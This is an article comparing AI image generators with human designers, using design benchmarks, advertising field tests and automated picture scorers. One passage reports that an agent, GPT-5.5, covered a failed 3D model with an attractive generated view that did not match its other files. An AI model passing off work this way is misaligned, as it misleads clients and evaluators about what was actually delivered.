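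The researchers then trained a separate program on each designer's choices and tested whether it could predict that designer's other choices. These programs were right 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for a program trained on all twenty designers' choices. If the disagreement were only noise, the shared program should have been much more accurate, because it had twenty times as many examples. But the gap is less than 3 points, and each designer's test had only 120 pairs.

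*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations, personal taste and noise, on about 200 members of the public, who rated pictures from FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. When two people preferred opposite pictures in a pair, a program that had seen their earlier ratings predicted each person's choice 61 per cent of the time. A program that ignores who is judging can only get 50 per cent on such pairs. For new people with only a few ratings, the first program's accuracy was 55 per cent. These results are evidence of personal taste. But leaving out pairs that a person had scored almost equally raised overall accuracy from 66 per cent to nearly 80, so many small differences in score were probably noise.

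They also used the program to improve prompts for particular people and had participants compare the results. On the Elo scale, the original pictures scored 1,016, those adapted to somebody else's taste scored 1,038, and those adapted to the viewer's own taste scored 1,065. Tastes that people share therefore accounted for a gain of 22 points, nearly as much as the further 27 points from matching the individual. Both gains are small, since a 27-point difference means viewers would choose a picture adapted to their own taste over one adapted to someone else's about 54 times in 100.

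Designers still need to be tested as Leder and colleagues tested their participants, by showing the same people the same pictures again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how uncertain each designer was, and they noticed some changing their minds while deciding. *TASTE* has only one ranking per designer for each prompt. If designers repeated their own choices about 90 per cent of the time, most of their disagreement with one another would be due to taste, whereas if they did so only 60 per cent of the time, it would mostly be noise.

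The panels are also small, and Contra recruited the designers for two of the three main studies. People could qualify for *TASTE* by having taken part in Contra's earlier research, so the two panels may overlap. Contra has a commercial reason to show that designers' ratings are worth collecting. Peng and colleagues found similarly modest agreement among designers recruited elsewhere, so the low figures probably aren't specific to Contra's network. The results on which generator designers preferred are less certain, because replacing one of five judges can reverse any 3–2 majority, and nearly half of the pairs in *TASTE* were that close.

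## What paid design work asks of a picture beyond its looks

The designers in the preference studies only had to choose the picture they liked better. Paying clients want more than an appealing picture. The library, for example, needs files that a printer can print, that its staff can edit when the opening hours change, and that match everything else it has published.

### What the client receives

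Besides the right wording, the poster needs the library's own typeface and its exact green, which designers specify as a set of numbers.

Designers usually build a poster in layers, with the photograph, the coloured panel and each block of type as separate objects. Someone can then retype a closing time without touching the photograph, which isn't possible with a generator's flat image.

Logos and icons usually need a vector file, which stores shapes as drawing instructions, such as a circle's centre, radius and colour. A vector logo stays sharp on a bookmark or the side of a van, but a flat picture has a fixed number of dots. An A2 poster printed at 300 dots per inch needs about 4,960 by 7,020 dots, and a picture 2,048 dots wide would cover it at about 124 dots per inch. Software can enlarge the picture, but only by adding detail that the original lacks.

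The library also wants a tall bookmark, a wide web banner and a square picture for social media. Cropping the poster to the shape of a banner would cut off the headline, so each format needs its own layout. The four pieces must still look related so that residents who saw the poster recognise the banner.

### Fifty design tasks, two of them mostly solved

*Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models handle this kind of material. The researchers, who published the benchmark in April, work at Lica World, the company that ran *TASTE* with Contra. They built 50 tasks from professional templates with all their layers intact, so they know the position, typeface and colour of every element. The tasks cover layout, typography, vector graphics, templates and animation, and the researchers gave them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

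A task counted as mostly solved if the best model scored above 95 per cent, partially solved between 80 and 95, and unsolved below 80. The team set these limits with design experts, because somebody usually has to correct an error of even a few pixels by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 2 were mostly solved, 25 partially solved and 23 unsolved.

The two mostly solved tasks both involve recognising which templates belong to the same family, and simple programs do that about as well as the models. The best model picked the right typeface from 167 options only 23.7 per cent of the time. Models scored 6.4 out of 100 for finding the separate elements in a layout, even though a predicted box had to overlap the real one by only half to count as correct.

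The benchmark's own breakdown lists 49 tasks, and 33 of them test whether a model understands an existing design, including a few that involve repairing or editing its code. Those 33 tasks include 16 of the 23 that remain unsolved. Of the other seven unsolved tasks, four concern animation. The remaining three ask a model to make a still graphic by turning a brief into a layout, completing a half-finished layout, or writing a vector file from a description.

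The ability to read a design still matters to a designer who wants help, because a model can't follow an instruction to move the third image to the left if it can't locate that image. But the 23 unsolved tasks are weak evidence about whether a generator can make a good poster.

"Unsolved" also doesn't mean worse than a designer. Deganutti and colleagues had not yet published scores for people, and many designers would struggle to name one typeface among 167 from a flat picture. The researchers' own figures contradict their claim that models made no meaningful progress beyond chance on the unsolved tasks. For example, the best model put four animation frames in the right order 16 per cent of the time, while guessing would succeed about 4 per cent of the time (one in 24).

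The image models in the test were GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. OpenAI has since released three newer generations, so some of the results on making and editing pictures are probably out of date.

### When an almost-right design costs more than none

Deganutti and colleagues argue that an almost-right suggestion is "often worse than no suggestion at all". They say the designer has to stop, find the error, correct it and check the design again, which can hold up work for hours. They did not measure this, but an invented example shows when it would be true.

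Suppose a designer can make a banner by hand in 60 minutes. A generated banner takes 10 minutes to check and has a fault half the time. If the file is flat, each fault takes two hours to fix, so the average time is 10 + 0.5 × 120 = 70 minutes, and the designer would be faster working by hand. If the file has layers and each fault takes 20 minutes to fix, the average falls to 20 minutes.

However, the designer could throw away every faulty banner and make a replacement by hand. This would take 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes on average, which is still faster than working without the generator. An almost-right design therefore does harm mainly when a fault takes longer to fix than the designer expected, or when nobody notices it until the poster has been put up.

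### Twenty requirements in one picture

*BizGenEval* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, March 2026) tested finished pictures instead of separate skills. It gave 26 image generators 400 prompts for slides, web pages, posters, charts and scientific figures. Three quarters of the prompts describe real commercial designs in detail, some in about a thousand words. The rest test knowledge, for example whether the generator shows a balanced equation on a chemistry slide.

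Each prompt comes with 20 yes-or-no questions, ten easy and ten hard, for a total of 8,000. A model judge answers them. Every question a picture fails takes 20 points off a score of 100, so a picture that fails five of the ten hard questions scores zero on that part.

| Generator | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 93.7 | 76.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 92.5 | 68.5 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 79.2 | 48.8 |
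| GPT Image 1.5 | 81.6 | 35.9 |

Nano Banana Pro lost 23.3 points on the hard questions, so its average picture missed at least 1.2 of the ten requirements, compared with about 0.3 on the easy questions.

A client usually needs all 20 to be right. If mistakes occurred at random at these rates, about 21 per cent of Nano Banana Pro's pictures would have none. The true share is probably higher, because mistakes tend to be concentrated in the hardest prompts. The same calculation gives less than 1 per cent for GPT Image 1.5, whose successors came out too late to be tested.

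Like other checklist tests, this one doesn't judge the design itself, since the prompts already specify the layout and colours.

The earlier *IDEA-Bench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 professional image tasks with 275 separate cases and concluded that generators fell short of what designers need. The models it tested are now well over a year old, and the newer benchmark's best scores on easy questions suggest that basic faults have become much rarer.

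### Keeping a set together

*Design Anything, Design at Scale* tested whole projects of 6 to 24 items. It introduces Design Anything, a harness, or software that manages an AI model's tools and steps. The harness keeps a list of the client's requirements outside the model's working memory and checks which items are still missing. Once the model has chosen a picture as the concept, the harness can supply it as input for every later picture, so the generator doesn't have to recreate the product from a new description.

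In a project for a pair of AI glasses and their charging case, the system compared three concepts and chose one. It then used the chosen picture as an input for 16 more images, a video and a presentation.

One study compared Design Anything with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 228 briefs from 19 fields of design. Both used the same language model and the same image generator, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst.

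| Measure, per cent | Design Anything | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Requested items delivered | 97.3 | 98.1 |
| Factual requirements met in every item they applied to | 92.5 | 78.1 |
| The same, for projects with 24 items | 91.9 | 68.9 |
| Image pairs showing the same product, character or place | 90.2 | 75.3 |

Since the generator was the same, the differences come from the software around it. Codex delivered nearly every file, but it made more errors in names and dimensions as the projects grew. For the library, a similar error would be a poster and a bookmark with different times, such as 10 p.m. and 9 p.m.

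To pass a stricter test, a project had to include every type of item requested, get the critical facts right and have documents of the required length. Design Anything passed on 140 of the 228 projects and Codex on 125. Design Anything passed on 31 of the 38 smallest matched projects but, despite its better factual record, on only 14 of the 38 largest, where Codex passed on 19.

Twelve professional designers also compared complete sets from five versions of these systems, without knowing which system had made which set. In 1,019 choices on 185 briefs, they picked the set they would rather hand to the client or called it a tie. When both systems used the same language model, the designers chose Design Anything over Codex 70 per cent of the time.

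Every set in this comparison was machine-made, and the designers could not reject both sets in a pair. Like the public votes, their choices don't show how many sets were good enough.

The designers' choices also differ from the automatic scores. JarvisHub, another of the systems, did not deliver 12 per cent of the items and scored 65 out of 100 for visual consistency, while OpenDesign did not deliver 5 per cent and scored 88. Yet the designers' estimated preference was 49 per cent for JarvisHub and 22 per cent for OpenDesign. The researchers did not ask why, but the designers may have cared more about how individual pictures looked than about whether every file was there.

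### Whole freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 paid projects, mostly from freelancers on the job site Upwork, each with its brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI agent, a model that can use software over many steps, receives the same brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project but dropped it because work such as design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards.

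In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 6 of 240 projects (2.5 per cent). Across all the agents, 46 per cent of the work was poor quality, 36 per cent was incomplete, 18 per cent had corrupted files and 15 per cent was inconsistent. In one project, a house looked different from one view to the next. Some work failed in several ways. The few successes included ads and logos.

The evaluators agreed 94 per cent of the time, but agreement was easy because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. The figure therefore doesn't show that judgements were more consistent here than in *TASTE*, where agreement was weak.

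The scores then rose quickly. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, or 99 of the 240 projects. Fable 5.1, the previous model in the series, scored 17.9 per cent.

These scores are for agents with many tools, which may include an image generator. In the mid-2026 tests, each agent had a computer with more than 30 professional programs, including GIMP for photo editing, Inkscape for vector drawing and Scribus for page layout. It could work for up to 24 hours, while a second agent criticised its work as a demanding client would. An agent like this can deliver layers, vector files and several formats, which an image generator alone usually can't.

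In the same tests, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic views of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures, so it supplied an attractive view from an image generator instead. Evaluators who looked only at that view would have approved a bathroom that wasn't in the other files.

The 41.3 per cent score covers every kind of project, from architecture to audio. According to Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, an article about the original paper, 11 per cent of the projects, or about 26, are graphic design. The 99 successes could include all of these or none. The early successes with ads and logos suggest that agents do better on graphic design than on most categories, but we can't confirm this from the overall score.

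Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that needs interaction with the client. The library's poster might need it, because the staff may not know that they dislike the green until they see it. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this test and two others are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI can do the whole job.

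### Three years of blog covers

Evil Martians, a software studio, puts a custom illustration on every article on its blog and has twice tried image generators for this work. In 2023 a designer there gave Midjourney three ideas that illustrators had already drawn, and described the results in *Midjourney vs. human illustrators*.

| Cover | Illustrator | Staff time with illustrator | Staff time with Midjourney |
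|---|---|---|---|
| A cat playing with a ball | 6 days | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| A Martian spaceship | 2 weeks | 1 hour | 20 minutes |
| Scales with one parcel against many | 10 days | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours, without success |

Midjourney was much faster from start to finish, but it took more of the designer's own time on two of the three covers. The parcels picture was well finished but failed because the scales never showed the comparison the article was about. The designer also couldn't ask for a bigger ball without changing the whole picture.

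By 2025 the generators were much better, and the studio Evil Martians tried again to make its covers without an illustrator. In a 2026 article, the studio reports that the tools usually got "90% there", but the last 10% took most of the time. Its green alien mascot looked fine in a single picture, but the mascot's proportions and expression changed from cover to cover. The covers also needed a set size and often a transparent background, so somebody had to clean up every picture. Even small edits with Nano Banana blurred the image.

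One cover came out almost perfect, and a member of staff opened Photoshop to fix a small inconsistency. Two hours later, a colleague asked whether this was the best use of her time. In a case like this, an almost-right picture takes more time than having no picture, because the fault looks too small to justify starting again.

The studio now agrees on a one-line idea for each cover and sends it to an agency, which combines image generation with a human illustrator. The agency first turned the flat mascot into a 3D model, which it can pose for any scene and then use to guide the generator. The studio puts the cost of its own time on an AI-only cover at $600 to $700, for eight hours or more. At about $80 an hour, its figures compare as follows:

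| Method | Price | Staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | $200–300 | 1–2 hours | $280–460 |
| AI tools alone | $20 | 8 hours or more | $660 or more |
| AI and an illustrator, through the agency | $100 | 1–2 hours | $180–260 |

These are one company's rough estimates, and the price per cover may not include the work of building the 3D mascot. The mascot had also varied when different illustrators drew it, so the generator didn't create that problem. But the comparison shows that the price of a generated picture can be misleading, because the tools cost $20 and using them was still the most expensive option.

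### Designers with and without a generator

In *Creativity in the Age of AI*, Fu, Bin and colleagues (2024) asked 36 designers to make social media ads for a university research group. Each designer worked for 25 minutes with ChatGPT's image generator and 25 minutes without it, in random order. They could fix the generator's lettering with other tools.

Five members of the research group, who were in effect the clients, then rated 105 ads without knowing which ones had involved AI. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the AI-assisted ads as more creative (3.91 against 3.46) and weirder (4.26 against 3.46). Their ratings did not differ significantly on how attractive the ads were, how well they represented the group or how well they were expected to perform.

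The raters liked the colours of the AI-assisted ads but found several too busy and some of the text illegible, which matches the complaints about the cluttered library poster. So the generator helped with ideas, the area where generated posters did worst in *DesignTaste*, but didn't make the ads more useful to the client.

The generator was an early one, and newer ones handle text much better. Most of the designers were under 30, and the researchers recruited them partly through a university, so they may have had little professional experience. Sessions lasted only 25 minutes, and with more time to correct the generator's mistakes, the designers might have kept the ideas and removed the clutter.

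### How many attempts a usable picture takes

A generator doesn't have to be reliable to be useful, because people can keep trying and throw the failures away. Suppose one picture in five is usable. The average number of attempts needed to get one is 1/0.2, or 5. The formula that applied to Alexander's bet gives the chance of at least one usable picture in ten attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 = 1 − 0.107 = 0.893

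or about 89 per cent. Fourteen attempts raise it above 95 per cent. At a few cents a picture, the main cost is the time somebody spends checking them, which is short for a wrong date and much longer for an odd shadow.

A matching set takes more attempts than a single image. At the same rate, Alexander's twelve stained-glass windows would take 60 attempts on average, even if every usable window matched the others. If only half of the usable windows matched the first one, the remaining eleven alone would take 110 attempts on average.

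This arithmetic assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which often isn't true. The designer at Evil Martians in 2023 spent two and a half hours rewording the prompt for the scales, and every picture had the same kind of fault. Likewise, if a generator only returns flat images, more attempts won't produce a layered file.

This problem can occur with the same usable share of one in five. Suppose a generator always fails on 60 per cent of briefs, and half of its pictures for the other 40 per cent are usable. One picture in five is still usable overall, but ten attempts at a random brief have only about a 40 per cent chance of producing a usable picture, because more attempts help only with the briefs that the generator can handle.

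In this example, a designer can learn a lot from the first few failures. Before the first attempt, the chance that the brief is one the generator can't handle is 60 per cent. After three failures in a row it is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5^3) = 0.92

so the designer should change the method, for example by drawing the scales by hand and using the generator for the background.

Finding out which kind of failure to expect takes several pictures for each brief and a judgment of whether each one is usable. Average ratings aren't enough. Designers rated the usability of ad images in the Human Creativity Benchmark at around 4 out of 5 on average, which could mean that every picture needs a small correction, or that half are ready to use and half need substantial work. The benchmark also has only one picture per prompt, so it can't show whether a second attempt would have fixed the faults.

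## How audiences respond to generated pictures

Online advertisers can cheaply let the audience judge a graphic by measuring its click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared. The results for generated ads depend a good deal on what they are compared with, which ranges from a $9 stock photo to a professional designer's campaign.

### Freelancers and a stock photo

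Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), in *The power of generative marketing*, ran three studies with seven generators from late 2023 and early 2024, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. The first study used 2,400 real marketing pictures, some from companies and some from customers. A program described each picture in words, and the generators made new pictures from the descriptions. Online raters then scored the real and generated pictures from 1 to 7. Four of the seven generators scored higher than the real pictures on quality, but by 0.16 points at most.

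The second study comes closer to commissioned design. The researchers wrote four briefs for Red Bull, including one for a large outdoor banner, and paid three freelancers $100 a picture on condition that they didn't use AI. Then 1,575 people each rated one picture on the same scale. DALL-E 3's pictures scored 0.65 points higher than the freelancers' for quality, 0.56 higher for matching the brief and 0.42 higher for creativity, but only 0.01 higher for intention to buy the drink.

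Each freelancer had only one attempt. One designed a lime-flavoured can when the brief asked for mint, and another delivered an illustration instead of a photorealistic selfie. A real client would have sent both back. The freelancers listed rates of $15 to $30 an hour, while the designers in *TASTE* earned about $90. So DALL-E 3 beat first drafts by inexpensive freelancers, on four briefs for one brand.

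The third study was a real ad campaign on Meta's platform for a company that teaches online marketing. The company's chief executive bought a $9 stock photo of two hands holding puzzle pieces against a sunset, and each generator made its own version from a description of that photo. Over five days the ads drew 907 clicks from 173,022 appearances. DALL-E 3's picture had a click-through rate of 0.80 per cent, compared with 0.53 for the photo. The other six generators' pictures had rates between 0.40 and 0.54, level with the photo or below it.

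DALL-E 3's lead is large enough to hold up after correcting for the chance that one of the seven generators tested would do well by luck. It's less clear that the generator itself caused the lead. Each generator made only one picture, and DALL-E 3's happened to show the scene as if the viewer were holding the puzzle pieces, which Hartmann and colleagues think may have helped. The idea of the puzzle pieces also came from the stock photo.

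### Ads by professionals

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose used a harder comparison, testing ads that human experts had made for cosmetics and beauty brands against versions that AI had edited and ads that AI had generated from scratch. The details of their field test come from *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a post by Dataïads, a company that sells AI advertising software. The test covered 105,999 ad appearances on Google's display network. The experts' ads had a click-through rate of 3.73 per cent and the generated ones 4.44 per cent, a gain of 19 per cent. The edited ads were no better than the originals.

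According to the abstract of Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), the generated ads were easier to take in and stirred more emotion, while the edited ones looked less true to life. The researchers conclude that AI works best with few constraints. Clicks rose by about another 15 per cent when the AI redesigned the product's packaging as well. That was the best result, but designers could rarely reproduce it, because paid work nearly always requires them to show the packaging the company sells.

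The newest field test, by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura, did check whether the brand would accept each picture. It ran on Instagram for an outdoor-activities company, with AI-generated backgrounds. The abstract of *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* describes an image generator joined to two prediction programs, one for clicks and one for brand acceptability. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports average click-through rates of 0.98 per cent for this system, 0.78 for a rival AI system that aimed only for attractive pictures, and 0.65 for a professional designer.

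This is the best result so far for generated pictures against a designer, but the system learned from data on what people clicked, so the comparison tests that feedback as much as the image generator. A designer who could see the same data might also improve. Eighteen months later, the researchers ran the system's pictures against the company's latest human-designed campaign, without retraining the system. The generated pictures still led, by 3.38 per cent to 3.24 per cent, but their lead had shrunk from about 50 per cent to about 4 per cent.

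### The advertiser's own picture

Each of these tests covers one campaign or one type of product, but *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) covers many. It uses data from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites. In July 2023, Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that made pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. The researchers looked for cases in which an advertiser had launched several versions of one ad on the same day, some with generated pictures and some with pictures it had uploaded. They found 4,633 such ads from 202 advertisers. The human-made pictures were whatever the advertiser had available, which could have been snapshots or agency work.

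In the raw totals, the generated pictures had a click-through rate of 0.76 per cent and the uploaded ones 0.65 per cent. But when each ad was compared only with its sibling ads, the generated pictures drew about 4 per cent fewer clicks, with a margin of error from 13 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more. A gain of 19 per cent is well outside that range, at least for the average picture from a 2023 generator.

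The average hides a large difference between generated pictures. Five online raters judged whether each picture looked human-made or AI-generated, and the researchers turned their answers into a score s from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely AI). Compared with an uploaded picture that had the same score, a generated picture's clicks changed by a factor of roughly

e^(0.287 − 0.518 × s)

At s = 0 the factor is 1.33, or a third more clicks, and at s = 1 it is 0.79, or a fifth fewer. The two kinds of picture get equal clicks at about s = 0.55, and the average generated picture scored 0.49.

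Exner and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of AI, but simple faults in the pictures could produce the same pattern. Raters were more likely to suspect AI when a picture had strong colours or lettering. Generators of that period often garbled lettering, and a garbled headline would lose clicks whoever made it. Either way, ordinary readers clicked less on pictures that had the AI look, which gives its critics some support. Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in a presentation also titled *AI in disguise*, report that pictures from newer models still vary in how artificial they look.

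Two other field tests had different results. *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025) compared AI-generated fashion items with human-designed ones in the same online shops. The generated items got 15.6 per cent more clicks, and their conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a sale, was 17.3 per cent higher. But the clothes differed as well as the pictures, and the researchers think that AI-generated fashion models helped small shops that couldn't afford good photography. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) tested ads on the social network X, where they were shown 4.9 million times. Ads by human–AI teams did no better or worse than ads by all-human teams.

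### Favourite pictures and who people think made them

In late 2024 Scott Alexander showed his readers 50 pictures and asked which ones were AI-generated. Humans had made 24 of them, ranging from fifteenth-century panel paintings to digital illustration, and image generators had made the other 26. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The typical person got 60 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

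Alexander also asked people to name their favourite picture. Among the 9,152 who did and had judged who made it, 55.6 per cent chose an AI-generated picture, although such pictures made up only 52.2 per cent of the others they judged. Six of the ten most popular favourites were AI-generated. People called their favourite human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.6 per cent for everyone else judging the same pictures. The gap appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as large for the AI-generated ones as for the human ones.

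Even people with the lowest opinion of AI art picked an AI-generated favourite 47 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of those who did believed that a person had made it. People may enjoy a picture more when they think a human made it, or they may infer that a human made it because they enjoy it. The survey can't separate these explanations because respondents chose their favourite last. The researchers found the same link between enjoyment and belief in a human author in an older experiment on poems, where readers gave their ratings before guessing the author.

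The result shows that people who would object to AI art on principle can like a good generated picture when they don't know AI made it. It does not show that the public prefers AI art. The lead is 3.5 percentage points on one set of 50 pictures, and a different set could reverse it. People who make AI art submitted the generated pictures, and Alexander removed those with obvious defects, so the test left out the pictures that a designer normally has to throw away. The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take part.

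### Telling people that AI made the picture

Ekart and Ahtik (2026), in *Authorship disclosure and consumer perception of AI-generated graphic design*, tested how people's responses change when they are told that an ad is AI-generated. At the University of Ljubljana, they prepared 24 pairs of ads for one earring design. In each pair, one ad was laid out in Photoshop with photographs taken for the study, and the other was made with ChatGPT 4o over several rounds of correction. Both followed the same plan for layout, background and lettering. One group chose between the ads without labels, and a separate group saw a label on every AI-generated ad.

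| Share choosing the AI-generated ad | No labels (57 people) | Labels (70 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.4% | 37.5% |
| Men | 41.2% | 43.1% |
| Everyone | 42.2% | 40.1% |

The label made little difference overall. Ekart and Ahtik report that disclosure was a significant predictor in their model, but the fall of 2.1 points could be due to chance even if all 3,048 choices were independent, and they weren't, because each person made 24. Women may have reacted more than men, though the unlabelled group had only nine men. The unlabelled group also knew that one ad in each pair was AI-generated, so they could look for signs of it.

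People preferred the photographed ads with or without labels. Those ads were made for this product and showed the actual earrings, while the researchers couldn't combine real product photos with AI-generated people. The photographed ads did much better in this test than the stock photo did against DALL-E 3. The test covered one pair of earrings and used an older generator, but it suggests that custom ads are harder for AI images to beat than stock photos are.

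Labels had a far larger effect in the beauty campaign. Dataïads reports a click-through rate of 2.56 per cent for ads with an AI label, 31.5 per cent below the rate for the experts' unlabelled ads. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a preference test, where people chose AI ads 59.1 per cent of the time overall, but the ads did 21.2 points worse among people who correctly identified them. Someone deciding in a second whether to click may react more strongly to a label than a participant who has agreed to study 24 pairs of earrings. The European Union's AI Act requires clear markings on AI content, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Where such rules apply, the unlabelled results overstate what an advertiser would get.

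### What a click leaves out

People click on an ad when something catches their eye, but the click may not lead to anything else. Among the Taboola ads meant to produce sales, people who clicked on a generated picture were not reliably more or less likely to buy. Some ads on that network have headlines like "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!", and a picture that attracts clicks under that headline might do an established company more harm than good.

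Clicks don't measure originality, either. In *DesignTaste*, the generators lost to prize-winning posters mainly because their work was less original, and these campaigns would not have detected that weakness.

Researchers have started to test whether generated pictures suit a brand. *Automated Alignment* (2024) reports that AI can convey chosen traits of a brand's personality without getting less engagement than the brand's own marketing. But people learn to recognise a brand over years of consistent use, and a campaign lasting days or weeks can't measure that. Hartmann and colleagues list it as an open question whether AI models can learn a firm's "visual brand essence".

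Arnold's complaint about sameness on the web also applies to ads. After Taboola launched its tool, advertisers used it for only 3 per cent of their pictures, so a generated picture mostly appeared among human-made ones. Any advantage from looking different would shrink as more firms used generated pictures. An advertiser who tests constantly would see clicks fall and change the style, but the library, which prints one poster a year and doesn't track who looks at it, wouldn't notice that its poster had come to look like those of the dentist and the gym.

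People who side with the audience can reasonably reply that most commercial graphics only need to work at first glance. A banner for a weekend sale is used for a few days and doesn't need to be original. If a picture that costs a few cents draws as many clicks as one that costs $100, the advertiser saves nearly $100, and a designer who dislikes the picture has no obvious reason to complain. The evidence mostly supports this view for that kind of work, although the Ljubljana ads show that purpose-made photography can still perform better.

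These experiments don't show that designers are poor judges of such work. The ads were grouped by who made them, not by designers' ratings, so the results can't show whether the ads designers prefer get fewer clicks. To test that, designers could rank a set of banners before a campaign, and the advertiser could run all of them to see whether the ranking predicts clicks.

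## Whether software can stand in for designers as judges

Developers of image generators can need millions of judgments to choose training pictures and compare versions of a model. They need these judgments quickly, so they rely on software that scores pictures automatically. If the software's scores differ from designers' preferences, the difference will affect the pictures the generator makes.

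Figma, which makes design software, says that off-the-shelf models often can't judge design quality reliably, according to Fast Company Middle East.

### How close a picture is to its text

CLIPScore measures how similar a picture is to its prompt. It uses CLIP, the model that also helps GenEval check colours. OpenAI trained CLIP on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. One half of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other half turns a text into a list of the same length. Training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption more similar, and the lists for mismatched pictures and captions less similar.

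To score a picture, a program compares its list v with the prompt's list t by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

cos = (t · v) / (|t| × |v|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. Suppose the prompt's list is (3, 4) and two pictures' lists are (4, 3) and (5, 0). All three have length 5. The first picture scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the second 15/25 = 0.6, so the first fits the prompt better. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, and even good matches usually reach only about 0.3, so CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and counts negative values as zero.

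CLIP represents the whole prompt as a single list of numbers, which captures relationships poorly. For the prompt "a horse riding an astronaut," an image of an astronaut riding a horse can score almost as well as a correct one. CLIP also learned from web captions, which rarely mention hierarchy or spacing. The library's cluttered poster, with its clock, books and readers, would probably score higher than the dark street with one lit window.

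### Scores learned from people's opinions

Preference models such as PickScore, ImageReward and HPS usually start from CLIP or a similar model called BLIP. Developers collect people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. The model gives each picture a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one picture to the other. Training adjusts the model so that the formula gives higher probabilities to the choices people made.

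For example, suppose the program gives picture A a score of 1.0 and picture B a score of 1.5, but the person chose A. The formula gave A a 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38 per cent, chance of being chosen. Training raises A's score a little and lowers B's, then repeats this for hundreds of thousands of choices. HPSv2.1, one of the best-known preference models, was trained on more than 640,000 comparisons.

The public collections of choices consist mostly of photo-like pictures, so few of the comparisons would have taught a program anything about headlines. People can largely agree about flaws in such pictures, such as a deformed hand. Developers may also discard disagreement on purpose. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that annotators for HPSv3, the next version, had to match professional artists 80 per cent of the time. Its developers then trained only on pairs where confidence in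 the annotators' shared verdict exceeded 95 per cent. This filter makes sense for deformed hands, but it removes most of the pairs on which tastes differ.

Aesthetic predictors, such as LAION's, are small programs that use CLIP's list for a picture to predict how people would rate it from 1 to 10. They aren't given the prompt, so the poster with 41 January gets the same score whether or not the library asked for that date.

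### Asking a model to compare two pictures

A general AI model can judge graphics without special training. A program sends it the brief, two pictures labelled A and B, and a question such as "Which has the better typography?", and the model returns a letter. Because the question is in ordinary words, the same model can also judge colour, spelling or mood, and can output an explanation of its choice.

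When a software judge compares two images, its choice may depend on the order in which they are shown, which is called position bias. For example, it may pick the poster labeled A, then pick A again after the posters are swapped. A common correction is to ask about every pair in both orders and, if the judge contradicts itself, count the pair as a tie worth half a point.

Zhu and colleagues used this correction when they tested six model judges on the *TASTE* designers' rankings. The smallest judge, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, picked the same slot both ways on 77.5 per cent of pairs. On the other 22.5 per cent, it agreed with the majority of designers 63 per cent of the time. Its overall score was therefore about

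0.775 × 0.5 + 0.225 × 0.63 = 0.53

where 0.5 is what a coin would get. A Qwen model eight times larger had much less position bias, at 46 per cent, but agreed with the designers on only 57 per cent of the pairs where it was consistent. Its overall score was almost the same, at 53.6 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the judges are more capable than their scores suggest, because position bias lowers those scores. This may be too hopeful. The smaller model probably gave consistent answers mainly on easy pairs, while the larger one also gave them on hard pairs, where it was often wrong. If so, removing the bias wouldn't raise a judge to 63 per cent across all pairs.

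### Nine scorers against five designers

Besides the six judges, the *TASTE* test included two preference models and LAION's aesthetic predictor. This is how often each agreed with the majority of five designers:

| Scorer | All nine criteria | Visual hierarchy | Requested text correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 54.3% | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 53.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 53.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
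| Qwen3-VL 4B | 53.0% | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.8% | 50.2% | 54.0% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 52.5% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
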